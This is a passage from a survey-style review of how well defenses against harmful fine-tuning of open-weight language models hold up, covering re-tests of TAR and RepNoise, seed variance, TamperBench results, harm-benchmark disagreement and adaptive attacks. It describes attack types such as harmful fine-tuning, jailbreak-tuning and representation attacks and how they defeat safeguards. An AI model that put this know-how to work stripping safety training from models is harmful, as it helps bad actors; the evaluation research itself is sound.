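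The final TAR paper still leads with an average accuracy of 35.2% for biology, but it also gives the result for each attack. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, two raised it to 43% and 44%, and six raised it above 50%. The strongest attack raised it to 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

Even these figures are averages over three seeds. An average of 43% could mean that all three runs recovered some of the knowledge, or that two reached 30% and one reached 69%. A persistent attacker would get nearly all of the knowledge only in the second case, and we can't tell from the average which case occurred.

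The results for the other two subjects are more favorable to TAR. The strongest of 24 attacks raised accuracy to 38% on chemistry, compared with about 48% for the undefended model, and to 36% on cybersecurity, compared with about 46%. The re-test covered only the biology model, so it does not overturn these results, although they are also averages over three seeds.

Huang and colleagues write in their survey that the claims in the re-test "have become very controversial". They don't say who disputes which claim, so the remark gives readers no reason to doubt any particular result. Elsewhere in the survey, they cite the re-test without reservation as evidence that early defenses are sensitive to the user's training settings. The appendix to the TAR paper confirms two of the re-test's main findings about TAR: the hidden knowledge in version 1 and the variation at 1,000 steps.

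Rosati and colleagues had reported that higher learning rates could defeat RepNoise. The re-test showed that chance alone could also defeat it at learning rates where Rosati's team had reported success. In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues still repeat the original finding that RepNoise was the only method to keep harm low in every attack setting, but they add that such tests may overestimate how well defenses work. They also cite later work in which Rosati and others found that existing defenses struggle when the attacker trains with reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of supervised fine-tuning.

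In another outside test of RepNoise, reported in the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked several models in five ways and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 74.5% for RepNoise and 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This comparison is weaker than the re-test because the RepNoise model was a version of Llama 2, while the other model was a version of Llama 3.

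### How much scores vary without any defense

A score can also change when the attack stays the same and no defense is added. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and Alpaca, cutting Alpaca so that both datasets had 14,624 examples.

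They trained each combination five times with different seeds, made five passes over the data each time and saved a copy of the model after each pass. Another experiment, in which the Llama model was trained on its own answers, brought the total to 150 saved models. They tested these on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and used the benchmark's judge to decide whether each answer complied. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

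Fine-tuning made every combination substantially more harmful on average, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes over Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, although the data and settings were identical. The difference amounts to about 40 of the 440 requests.

Part of this gap comes from randomness in generating the answers rather than from the training. Fraser and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and at 0.7, where it picks with some randomness. The nine-point gap occurred at 0.7. With 440 requests, randomness in the answers alone could typically spread five scores over as much as four or five points. The nine-point gap was also the widest in any setting they tried.

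Even when Fraser and colleagues tested the same saved model five times at temperature 0.7, its score varied between runs. Scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. One model refused a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

Temperature also affected the Llama models, which were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0. However, the ranges of the five runs overlapped so much that a team with only one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

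These differences are large compared with the benefits that some papers report for their defenses. Vaccine's seven-point benefit at p = 0.1, for example, comes from one run per setting. If scores varied between runs as much as in the most extreme case here, their standard deviation would be about four points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of five to six points, so a seven-point benefit could easily be chance. Five runs per model would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. We don't know whether scores in the *Vaccine* experiment vary that much, because it used a different model, judge and type of data.

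Fraser and colleagues tested only small models, harmless data and requests in English, and call the study preliminary. They describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the names they link to belong to the versions without that training. If they used those versions, part of the increase in harmfulness may have come from the models learning to answer questions at all. That would affect their conclusion about lost safety more than their findings on variation.

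They recommend that researchers who claim one method is safer than another estimate the uncertainty in their measurements. They also ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models. Testing fewer models would deprive authors of a common way to make a paper convincing. Reviewers who ask for both repeated runs and many models may be asking for more computing time than most research groups have.

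*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) varied the harmful prompts and the judge, and found that changing either can change the conclusion about what fine-tuning does. Repeating a test with new seeds doesn't protect against this, because the scores could be nearly the same in every run and the conclusion could still reverse with another judge.

### Claimed resistance and resistance in outside tests

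*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap across the wider field. Developers of defenses often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other teams' tests, even the most resistant models have withstood only several hundred training steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps.

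The two halves of this comparison use different units. A training step uses one batch of examples, so the number of steps is:

steps = examples × passes over the data ÷ batch size

One pass over 10,000 examples takes 156 full batches of 64, or 2,000 batches of five. Five hundred steps with a batch size of 64 use 32,000 examples, counting repeats. A developer could therefore correctly report that a model resists 10,000 examples even if another team breaks it in 500 steps. The standard experiment in *Vaccine* uses only 1,000 examples but runs for 4,000 steps.

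TAR's developers first claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps and now claim it for hundreds, so the two claims use the same unit. The RepNoise claim was about 10,000 examples, not steps. This difference in units can't explain why RepNoise failed its re-test, because the re-test used the same data and settings as the original and changed only the order of the examples.

The evidence for the gap partly overlaps with the re-test, so treating them as independent would count the re-test twice. Casper and colleagues cite about a dozen papers for the figure of several hundred steps, and some of these, including the two from late 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Shadow Alignment, attacked models with only ordinary safety training. For methods designed to resist tampering, they cite three papers, one of which is the re-test by Qi, Wei and colleagues.

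However, the paper's 22 authors include members of all three teams in the earlier dispute: Frank Rudzicz from RepNoise, Dan Hendrycks from TAR and Peter Henderson from the re-test. They may not all agree with every sentence of such a broad paper, but their shared authorship suggests that the figure of several hundred steps is less controversial than the survey's remark implies.

Casper and colleagues also question whether longer resistance would help much. They estimate that an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. By that estimate, most people could still afford an attack that a defense had made ten times as long. They are unsure whether attackers are limited more by computing power or by the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data. Developers should report resistance in training examples if data is the main limit, and in steps or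 cost if computing power is.

Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows what the safe can withstand, though the rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open it. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of fine-tuning, the number of steps, the range of settings and the number of attempts. TAR's current claim of resistance to hundreds of steps includes only some of these details.

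### How far the results apply to other defenses

The re-test covers only two of the 38 defenses in the survey by Huang and colleagues. Even if Qi, Wei and colleagues had picked the two at random, two failures would not prove that most defenses fail. If only 22% of defenses would fail such a re-test, two picked at random would both fail about 5% of the time.

The researchers did not choose the papers at random, which could bias the result in either direction. They picked papers with clear threat models, and teams that define their attacker carefully may also test more carefully than others. But the claims for RepNoise and TAR are unusually ambitious, since both are meant to protect open-weight models.

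Much of the re-test doesn't apply to defenses such as Lisa or SafeInstr, because the provider of the fine-tuning service runs the training and an attacker can't search for settings that break the defense. A provider that trains models for thousands of customers will still sometimes get a harmful one by chance, despite the defense. The useful figure is how often that happens, which a single average score doesn't show.

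Repeated tests of other defenses have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defenses for their benchmark and checked some of them against the original findings. RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons that seem most important for safety, is meant to protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning. It brought no improvement in their tests, whether they ran their own version or the original code.

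SDD, which is designed to make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, did better. The results of the repeated tests didn't match the published ones exactly, but SDD did protect the model against an attack with 10 examples. After attacks with 50 and 100 examples, the model's general ability declined, as intended.

Hossain and colleagues ran these checks mainly to see whether they had built the defenses correctly, which is a narrower purpose than that of the re-test. A null result with the original code could also mean that the defense needs a particular model or dataset. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using RSN-Tune based on its paper alone.

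The weaknesses in the original tests are easier to generalize than the failures of the two defenses, because readers can look for them in any paper. Readers can check whether the researchers shuffled the data, how many seeds they used, whether they reported the worst run as well as the average, and whether the utility tests required the model to write answers.

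## What common benchmarks found

Several teams have tried to make defenses comparable by testing them under the same conditions. In TamperBench, the largest such effort, most defenses made almost no difference against strong attacks. One of these defenses still worked well on one model against a weaker attack, so whether a defense works depends heavily on the threat model.

### What a benchmark has to hold fixed

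A common benchmark should vary only the defense. It should use the same starting model, attack data, attack budget, judge and utility test for every defense, and run the same attacks on an undefended copy of the model.

Testing every defense with the same attack settings isn't always fair. In *Surgery*, the Surgery defense beat AsFT at the default learning rate but lost to it at ten times that rate, so a benchmark that used only one of these rates would give a misleading ranking. A benchmark can instead try the same number of attacks on each model, within the same range of settings, and compare the models under the strongest attack found for each. Defenses need similar tuning, because a developer would normally tune a defense for its own model before relying on it.

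The benchmark also needs a rule for attacks that damage the model. Without one, an attack could count as successful even if the model could no longer give useful answers, harmful or otherwise.

### Two attempts from 2025

Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defenses and found that over 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defense did. Their toolkit provides datasets, harm measures and defenses from all three stages through one interface. They demonstrated it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with seven user tasks and harmful ratios of 0, 0.05 and 0.3.

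In this small test, with Alpaca as the user's task and p = 0.3, the model failed to refuse 18.6% of harmful requests with Lisa, compared with 38.5% for both Vaccine and ordinary fine-tuning. When the data contained nothing harmful, Lisa did worse than the other two on some tasks, with failure rates of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for the others. A provider whose customers mostly upload harmless data might therefore prefer no defense to Lisa, at least by this measure, which relies on word matching.

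In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) focused on attacks. They tested three chat models on 50 StrongREJECT questions and repeated each attack three times. Before any attack, the Llama, Beaver and Mistral models gave harmful answers to 2%, 40% and 64% of the questions. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples raised these rates to 87%, 86% and 95%, almost eliminating the large initial differences in safety.

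The researchers combine harm and utility in one score:

score = (harmful answers, %)^0.3 × (accuracy on general questions, %)^0.7

With these exponents, doubling the harmful answers raises the score by 23%, while doubling accuracy raises it by 62%. Someone who cared more about harm could choose other exponents and get a different ranking of attacks.

Gong and colleagues also tested defenses for open-weight models and fine-tuning services separately. Methods that remove harmful knowledge before release made the original models less harmful but didn't withstand later fine-tuning. For services, the best option was to retrain the model for safety after the user's fine-tuning, using a method the researchers had developed themselves. They didn't test Vaccine, Booster or similar defenses, so their results can't help a developer choose among those.

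### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues developed TamperBench from SafeTuneBed but narrowed the focus to open-weight models and to defenses that a publisher can build in before release. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of various defenses had protected and released.

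Each model faced nine kinds of tampering:

- Two train the model on harmless data and represent users who weaken safeguards by accident.
- Three train it on harmful data, by full fine-tuning, by LoRA or with translated examples.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which uses harmful data to make the model comply when a prompt contains certain wording.
- One leaves the weights alone and changes how the model represents the prompt internally.

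The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks. An automatic search picked the settings for each trial, using earlier results to find ones that made the model more harmful. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000, and the attack could last from 16 to 1,024 steps.

The researchers then discarded every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen by more than 10% of its starting value, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. For example, a model that starts at 45% must score at least 40.5% after the attack for the attack to count. Without this rule, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

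The search maximizes only harm, and the utility rule applies afterwards. Some of the 40 trials may therefore be wasted on settings that ruin the model, and a search that optimized for both harm and utility might find stronger attacks. However, the highest of 40 noisy scores will tend to overstate the harm. This affects defended and undefended models alike, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

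### Results for the 21 models

For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller experiments with 30 trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, so larger models don't seem harder to attack.

One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. (Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, helped develop jailbreak-tuning.) Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. For a team that can run only one attack, either of these would therefore be nearly as harmful on average, provided that the team searches for good settings.

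A low score doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attack. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

Among the five defended models, CRL and TAR showed some benefit. CRL trains a model to represent all harmful prompts in a similar way, so that it can't answer them in detail. It lowered the average score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. The harmless-data figures are closer to an unlucky customer's results than to a typical customer's, because the search chose the training settings that did the most damage.

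TAR reduced the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from formatting, since the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the full answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found a loss of general ability when they re-tested TAR.

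The worst-case result also does not reflect some of what TAR achieved. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. An attacker who picked one attack at random would often have gotten poor results, but trying them all would have turned up one that scored 0.76.

### Seven defenses under the same attacks

The researchers also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 models separate from the 21 in the main comparison. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score across malicious attacks, not the worst case.

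| Defense | Harm after malicious attacks | Effect on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of no defense on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Not the main problem |
| TAR | 0.79 against 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no benefit on the other two | Large loss in the developers' own released model |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | Fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |

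CTRL rewrites safety data into text that is more predictable to the model. This rewriting doesn't seem to have caused the collapse in MMLU-Pro, because the score also fell, to 0.03, after training on the same data without it. T-Vaccine measured usefulness only after the user's fine-tuning, so the model may not have been meant to answer general questions before then.

The 10% utility rule works poorly for models as damaged as these. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a score of 0.08 is no better than guessing. Ten percent of that score is about four or five of the 560 test questions, less than the score's standard error. For the two Llama models with CTRL or T-Vaccine, whether an attack passes the rule is therefore largely a matter of chance.

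Some of the defenses also faced attacks they weren't designed for. RSN-Tune is meant to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning, and CRL is meant to defend against manipulated prompts and internal representations. Their failure against malicious fine-tuning matters to a publisher of open weights, but it doesn't contradict their developers' claims.

It's also possible that the rebuilt versions are weaker than the originals. Hossain and colleagues ran checks that make this less likely for some of the seven. For example, in a test on Llama-2-7B, their version of Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. Their version of T-Vaccine gave a harmful score of 7%, compared with 15% in the original paper. Both versions protected the model in these checks but failed in the full benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark's stronger attacks caused the failures.

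Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, who co-authored the benchmark, had also developed CRL, so its poor result is unlikely to reflect bias against it.

### The same defense under a weak and a strong attack

Because several of the defenses assume a weaker attacker, Hossain and colleagues added a LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tested Booster and a simplified version of TAR in three stages:

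1. They searched for the settings that made this weak attack most harmful to the undefended model.
2. They tried 30 combinations of settings for the defense and kept the one that best withstood that attack.
3. They attacked the tuned model again, with new searches for both the weak attack and the full-strength LoRA attack.

The third stage matters because the defense might have worked only against the exact settings the researchers used to tune it. The table shows the clearest improvements.

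| Tuned defense | Model | Weak attack, before and after tuning | Strong attack, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Simplified TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The "before" figures seem to refer to the defenses at their default settings. Under the strong attack, every combination of model and defense scored at least 0.82, whether tuned or not.

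On Qwen3-8B, Booster would seem to nearly solve the problem if tested only with the weak attack, and would seem useless if tested only with the strong one. Both results are correct, and they differ because what the attacker can do differs.

The weak attack uses very few harmful examples. At 16 examples per step, as in the other attacks, its 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. *Booster* trained its model on harmful examples about 2,000 times, counting repeats. The search over learning rates must have made up for much of this difference, since the weak attack still reached 0.56.

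The weak attack limits the harmful data but leaves the learning rate open, which doesn't match a fine-tuning service particularly well. A customer of such a service can upload as much harmful data as the filter lets through but usually can't choose the learning rate. A provider would learn more from a test that uses its own training settings and a wide range of ratios of harmful data.

We also don't know where between the two attacks Booster stops working. It might withstand 10% harmful data for 500 steps, or it might fail at 3%. Testing a few intermediate attacks would show how strong an attack a provider could face before the defense fails.

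Tuning the defenses also reduced the damage they did to model performance. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 at its default settings but by 0.08 after tuning, and the loss shrank in five of six comparisons. The full benchmark used mostly default settings, so its results probably overstate the damage careful developers would do to their models. They don't seem to understate the protection against strong attacks, at least for the two defenses that the researchers tuned.

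The simplified TAR comes from the code T-Vaccine's developers published. It simulates a one-step attack, while the original simulates 64 steps. *Targeted Vaccine* probably used this version as its TAR baseline. If so, it compared T-Vaccine with a much weaker defense than the one Tamirisa and colleagues built.

### How well harm benchmarks agree

TamperBench includes several harm benchmarks, but its main results use only StrongREJECT. To see whether this choice matters, Hossain and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's score changed in 48 combinations of a model and an attack, then calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks' changes. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the 48 cases in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

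| Benchmark compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | 0.54 |

These correlations are moderate. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 means that two benchmarks rank a pair of attacks by harm in opposite orders about 24% of the time. At 0.54, this happens about 31% of the time. Opposite rankings should be more common for defenses with similar scores, which researchers most need a benchmark to tell apart.

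This is enough to support the main finding, because a model that scores 0.85 is unlikely to score as safe on another benchmark. However, the four defenses all score within 0.04 of the undefended model, which is too close to rank them reliably on this evidence.

The choice of judge can change the results even when the questions stay the same. In the main results, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers using a written guide. When a small model trained to predict such scores was the judge instead, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.85 to 0.70 for CRL. CRL therefore shows a modest benefit only with the small judge. TAR's average with that judge was 0.41, which makes it look far better than its worst-case score does.

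Other studies have found larger disagreements. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless medical data and tested the model with seven safety benchmarks. It refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a similar conflict for a Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K. According to SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning made the model much safer, but a set of questions from BeaverTails showed the opposite.

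### Measuring the whole attack

Most tests measure harm before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue in *TAMPERTEST* (2026) that this misses how long a defense lasts. A model that stays safe for 400 steps gives more protection than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

Their benchmark fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the results over the attack:

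tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

The published values are all below 0.4, so the researchers evidently divided the integral by the length of the attack.

Suppose two models start with a product of 0.5 and end at 0.2. One stays at 0.5 until step 400 and then drops, while the other falls to 0.2 by step 100. A test of the end point gives them the same score, but their averages over the attack are 0.47 and 0.23.

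Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models, three of them with defenses. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without a special defense, came first with 0.358. Llama 3 scored 0.321 with LAT and 0.297 with RR. The model with TAR came last; the paper gives its score as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

The ranking can't separate how little hazardous knowledge a model has from how well it withstands training, because the integral combines the two. A model with no safeguards for the attack to remove would score 0.35 if it answered half of the hazardous questions and 70% of the general ones correctly and the attack changed neither rate. That score would nearly match the best model's.

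TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions, and the test counted each failure as safe. Multiplying safety by capability corrects for this, because TAR's average capability was only 0.144.

LAT's lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much. Their scores differed by only 0.005, while changing the attack's batch size shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022. Each test used just 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The base models also differed, since LAT was added to Llama 3 and the undefended model was Llama 3.1.

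In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) provide better support for measuring the whole attack. They applied six defenses to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They tested the model at 21 points during each 3,375-step attack. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale.

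On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528. Stopping the test early could have shown protection that later disappeared. Measuring harm only at the end can also make a defense look too good. With VAA, which emphasizes the safety examples on which the model does worst, harm on Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. An attacker could keep the copy of the model from the peak, although the attack also reduced the model's general ability.

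VAA also produced the best result, on the Zephyr model, where harm did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But before the attack, the defended model was much less capable than the undefended one, scoring 0.425 against 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and note that an even longer attack might still succeed.

An average over the attack may not be the best summary of such a curve. For someone who holds the weights, the number of steps needed to reach an unacceptable level of harm while the model is still useful matters more. This number corresponds to weak resistance in the *Immunization* framework. Publishing the whole curve would let readers choose their own threshold.

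### What the benchmarks leave out

TamperBench mainly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. It doesn't properly test defenses that keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as filtering the pretraining data. TamperTest measures such knowledge, but only in biology. A publisher worried about weapons needs to test for dangerous knowledge as well as refusals.

The results for larger models are also limited. Hossain and colleagues tested only two models above 8 billion parameters, with one attack on the Llama model and two on the Qwen model, and no defenses. The high scores suggest that undefended large models are just as vulnerable as small ones, but they don't show whether a defense that fails on a small model would also fail on a large one.

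The attack on internal representations was run without a search for the best settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. It did comparatively little harm to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but a search might have found more effective settings. In a separate experiment with LoRA, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The main experiments used 1,350 examples, so an attacker with more data might do somewhat better.

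*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance relative to a set of attacks, and a guarantee for the set has to hold for every attack in it. By that standard, a good result in TamperBench would concern only nine kinds of tampering, within certain ranges of settings, and would not establish resistance to other kinds.

A popular benchmark can also create a new convention. Many papers now use BeaverTails and its moderation model partly because earlier papers did. If TamperBench became equally common, developers might tailor defenses to StrongREJECT, MMLU-Pro and the 10% rule. The toolkit makes this easy because its search for defense settings directly minimizes the StrongREJECT score after an attack. A defense tuned this way should also be tested on questions and attacks that were not used in the tuning.

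The 10% rule also does not penalize a defense for the damage it does to the model, because the rule compares the attacked model with the defended model before the attack. TamperTest does penalize such damage, which is why TAR comes last there but has the lowest worst-case score of the five released defenses in TamperBench. Readers of TamperBench have to check the pre-attack MMLU-Pro score separately.

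### Whether defense papers use the benchmarks

Common benchmarks help only if developers of new defenses use them, and so far there is little sign that they do. Papers from early 2026 are weak evidence, because their experiments were probably planned before TamperBench was available. But papers from May to October 2026 also describe either the older BeaverTails design or experiments of their own.

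*Safety Anchor*, from May, mixes 10% BeaverTails data with a harmless task and uses the BeaverTails moderation model as the judge. *Beyond Average Safety*, from September, adds BeaverTails examples to the user's data at several ratios and tests the model on 700 other BeaverTails prompts. Both papers are therefore easier to compare with *Booster* than with TamperBench.

Other papers use new setups. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tunes models on just 10 harmful examples and then tests them on three safety benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a defense on models from several families, including one with 106 billion parameters, and registered its rules before taking the measurements they govern. It focuses on attacks that edit the weights to remove refusals, which aren't among the nine attacks in TamperBench. Registering the rules improves on common practice, but it doesn't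 help readers compare the defense with Booster or TAR.

Benchmark developers don't always build on each other's work either. Seth and colleagues present SafeTune, which is unrelated to SafeTuneBed, as a common library for four kinds of repair and defense. They compare it with six other tools, but not with SafeTuneBed or TamperBench. Li and colleagues ran their own unified tests for their 2026 review. Casper and colleagues still list standardized testing of many attacks and defenses as future work, although Stephen Casper is also an author of TamperBench.

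SafeTune's results are hard to compare with the others. In one comparison on harmless data, seven defenses, including TAR, Lisa and Surgery, did barely better than ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families. All of these figures come from single runs. The tables also give one result for "SafeGrad/Vaccine", but these are different defenses from different teams, so a reader can't tell which one did well.

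Researchers have practical reasons not to use TamperBench. It runs eight fine-tuning attacks with 40 trials each, so every defended model requires 320 training runs, not counting those needed to tune the defense. Many university groups can't afford that. The benchmark also concentrates on defenses that a publisher builds into a model before release, so it is of little use for evaluating methods like Lisa, which work only if the provider runs the user's training.

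Defenses are also harder to compare when their developers don't release the defended models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* compares its method with TAR and RepNoise but leaves out several newer defenses, partly for this reason. Without the original model, a benchmark team has to rebuild the defense, and the defense's developers can blame a poor result on the rebuilt version. If developers published the defended weights with their papers, other teams could attack the exact models the papers describe.

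## Whether the tests include an attacker who knows the defense

TamperBench attacks every model in the same nine ways. It tunes the settings of each fine-tuning attack to the model, but none of the attacks was designed around a particular defense. A real attacker can read the paper on a defense, work out why it stops an ordinary attack, and choose a different attack. This is called an adaptive attack, and most papers on defenses against harmful fine-tuning don't test one.

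### Why passing a test doesn't prove the claim

A paper that calls a model resistant to fine-tuning makes a claim about every attack its threat model allows. Let A be the set of those attacks, a(w) the weights after attack a, and φ the most harm the defender will accept. The claim is:

harm(a(w)) ≤ φ for every a in A

A single attack that scores above φ refutes this, but any number of attacks that stay below φ leave open whether another would exceed it. The highest score in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the harm that the worst allowed attack would do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defense but the defender has to show that no attack works.

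Most tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. Suppose the attacker has only five options for each of six choices, such as the dataset, the learning rate and the number of steps. That already gives 15,625 possible attacks. The original TAR evaluation used 28, which is a lot for this field but would be less than 0.2% of that total.

Statistics on the tested attacks can't show whether a defense will stop other attacks. If one attack fails 29 times in a row, we can rule out a success rate above 10% with about 95% confidence, but only for that attack. The defender chose the attacks in the paper, so they aren't a random sample of what real attackers would try, and an attacker will look for the ones the defender missed.

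Random tests can easily miss a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses of image classifiers, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who tries to cause it may succeed quickly.

Under the guidelines, testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a secret, like an encryption key, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A fine-tuning service could meet both conditions, for instance by drawing new safety examples at random for each customer's training run. But the publisher of an open-weight model can't replace anything once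 people have downloaded the weights.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

An attacker who wants a useful harmful model needs two things. The model must comply with harmful requests, and it must keep its general ability. If w′ stands for the weights after the attack and κ for the least ability the attacker can accept, the attack succeeds only if:

harm(w′) > φ and ability(w′) ≥ κ

A test that checks only whether a model complies with harmful requests can mislead. If an attack leaves a model that agrees to every request but can no longer reason, the test counts this as a break, although the attacker has gained very little. A defense like CTRAP, which is meant to ruin the model, would fail such a test even when it worked.

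The opposite mistake is to credit the defense with a low harm score when the score is low only because the attack wrecked the model. An attacker who knows that the defense works this way will look for an attack that leaves the model intact, and the test is not evidence that no such attack exists.

The fixed, 3,375-step attacks by Zloczower and colleagues show how much the second condition matters. The table gives three results at the highest learning rate used in these attacks, with harm scored on the StrongREJECT scale and ability measured as average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

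| Defense and model | Harm | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |

With Vaccine, the attacked model became more harmful and did better on the general benchmarks, so the defense clearly failed. With VAA, the final model did about as well as random guessing on four-option questions, so the attacker was left with a nearly useless model.

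The CTRAP result depends on where we set κ. The model kept 87% of its ability, so the attack would narrowly fail TamperBench's rule, which allows a 10% loss, but would pass a rule that allowed 15%. A 13% loss is still far smaller than the collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the second condition, arguing that attackers don't need to preserve general ability as long as they can get the harmful information they want. This seems right for someone who needs one dangerous answer and can use the original model for everything else. The condition still matters, because a model that can't write a coherent paragraph can't give useful instructions either. But their argument suggests that κ should measure the quality of the harmful answers, and a fall in mathematics scores is only a rough guide to that.

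### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had learned to distrust fixed tests before anyone tried to defend language models against fine-tuning. Their subject was adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. If x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that:

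‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the image the same label. Most strong attacks find x′ in many small steps, using the gradient at each step to find the change that would increase the classifier's error the most.

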